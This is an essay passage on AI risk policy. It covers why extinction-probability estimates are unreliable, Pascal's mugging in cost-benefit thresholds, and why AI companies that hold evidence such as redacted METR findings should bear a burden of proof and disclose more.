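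Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. No set of past cases resembles extinction by AI, so the risk can't be estimated the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones. There is also no theory for calculating it, as there is for the path of an asteroid. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check how accurate they are about events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor added that governments owe people a justification they could reasonably accept before restricting what they do, and that somebody else's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

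Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are poor. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. If a policy is worth adopting only when the risk is above a threshold of 1%, the experts' estimate supports it but the superforecasters' does not, so the estimates can't settle whether to adopt it. Unreliable numbers can still be useful if the threshold lies outside their range. A precaution with a threshold of 0.01% is worth taking on either estimate, and one with a threshold of 20% is not worth taking on either. Narayanan and Kapoor favoured policies that would do good across a wide range of views about the risk, which fits this approach.

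The formula stops being useful when the potential loss is enormous. If the loss is a trillion times the cost, p* is one in a trillion, and nobody can show that the probability of any disaster involving AI, nanotechnology or uploading is below that. An advocate could then justify almost any policy by describing a worse catastrophe. Philosophers call such arguments Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

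The same reasoning supports the opposite policy. Someone could claim that delaying AGI has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved humanity from some other disaster. To choose between the two policies, we would have to know which of two minuscule probabilities is larger, and we have no evidence of that. It is sensible to use the formula only when there is evidence that the probability is above the threshold, such as a measured capability, a test that went wrong or a plausible mechanism that experts have examined. Less evidence is then needed when the stakes are high, but some is still required.

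### Evidence held inside companies

All these rules assume that both sides can see the evidence, but in AI some of the most important evidence belongs to the companies. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from its study, and outsiders cannot gather it for themselves. When only one party can know a fact, courts sometimes make that party prove it, even if the burden would normally be on the other side.

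Under that principle, an AI company would carry the burden of proof whenever it wants others to rely on what it knows. If its chief executive tells legislators that AI will soon automate research, the company should provide supporting data. Otherwise, legislators should give the claim little more weight than any other opinion. A company that says its models are safe has a stronger duty to disclose, because other people bear part of the risk if it is wrong.

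Secrecy alone is not a sign of weak evidence. Anthropic would have reason to keep the data from competitors whether it pointed to rapid acceleration or to a slowdown. If Anthropic would redact equally often in both cases, the redactions have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. They do, however, limit how much readers can check for themselves instead of trusting METR.

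Companies that publish their methods, as CBN Nano Technologies has, have less need to publish all their data, because another laboratory can repeat the work. Nobody can repeat a year of work inside Anthropic, so the nearest substitute is to let several independent groups examine the same records and publish their conclusions separately. Companies could also release totals that reveal no trade secrets, such as how often employees finish tasks that AI agents fail. They could release sensitive figures after a year, when rivals would find them less useful but readers could still use them to check earlier forecasts.
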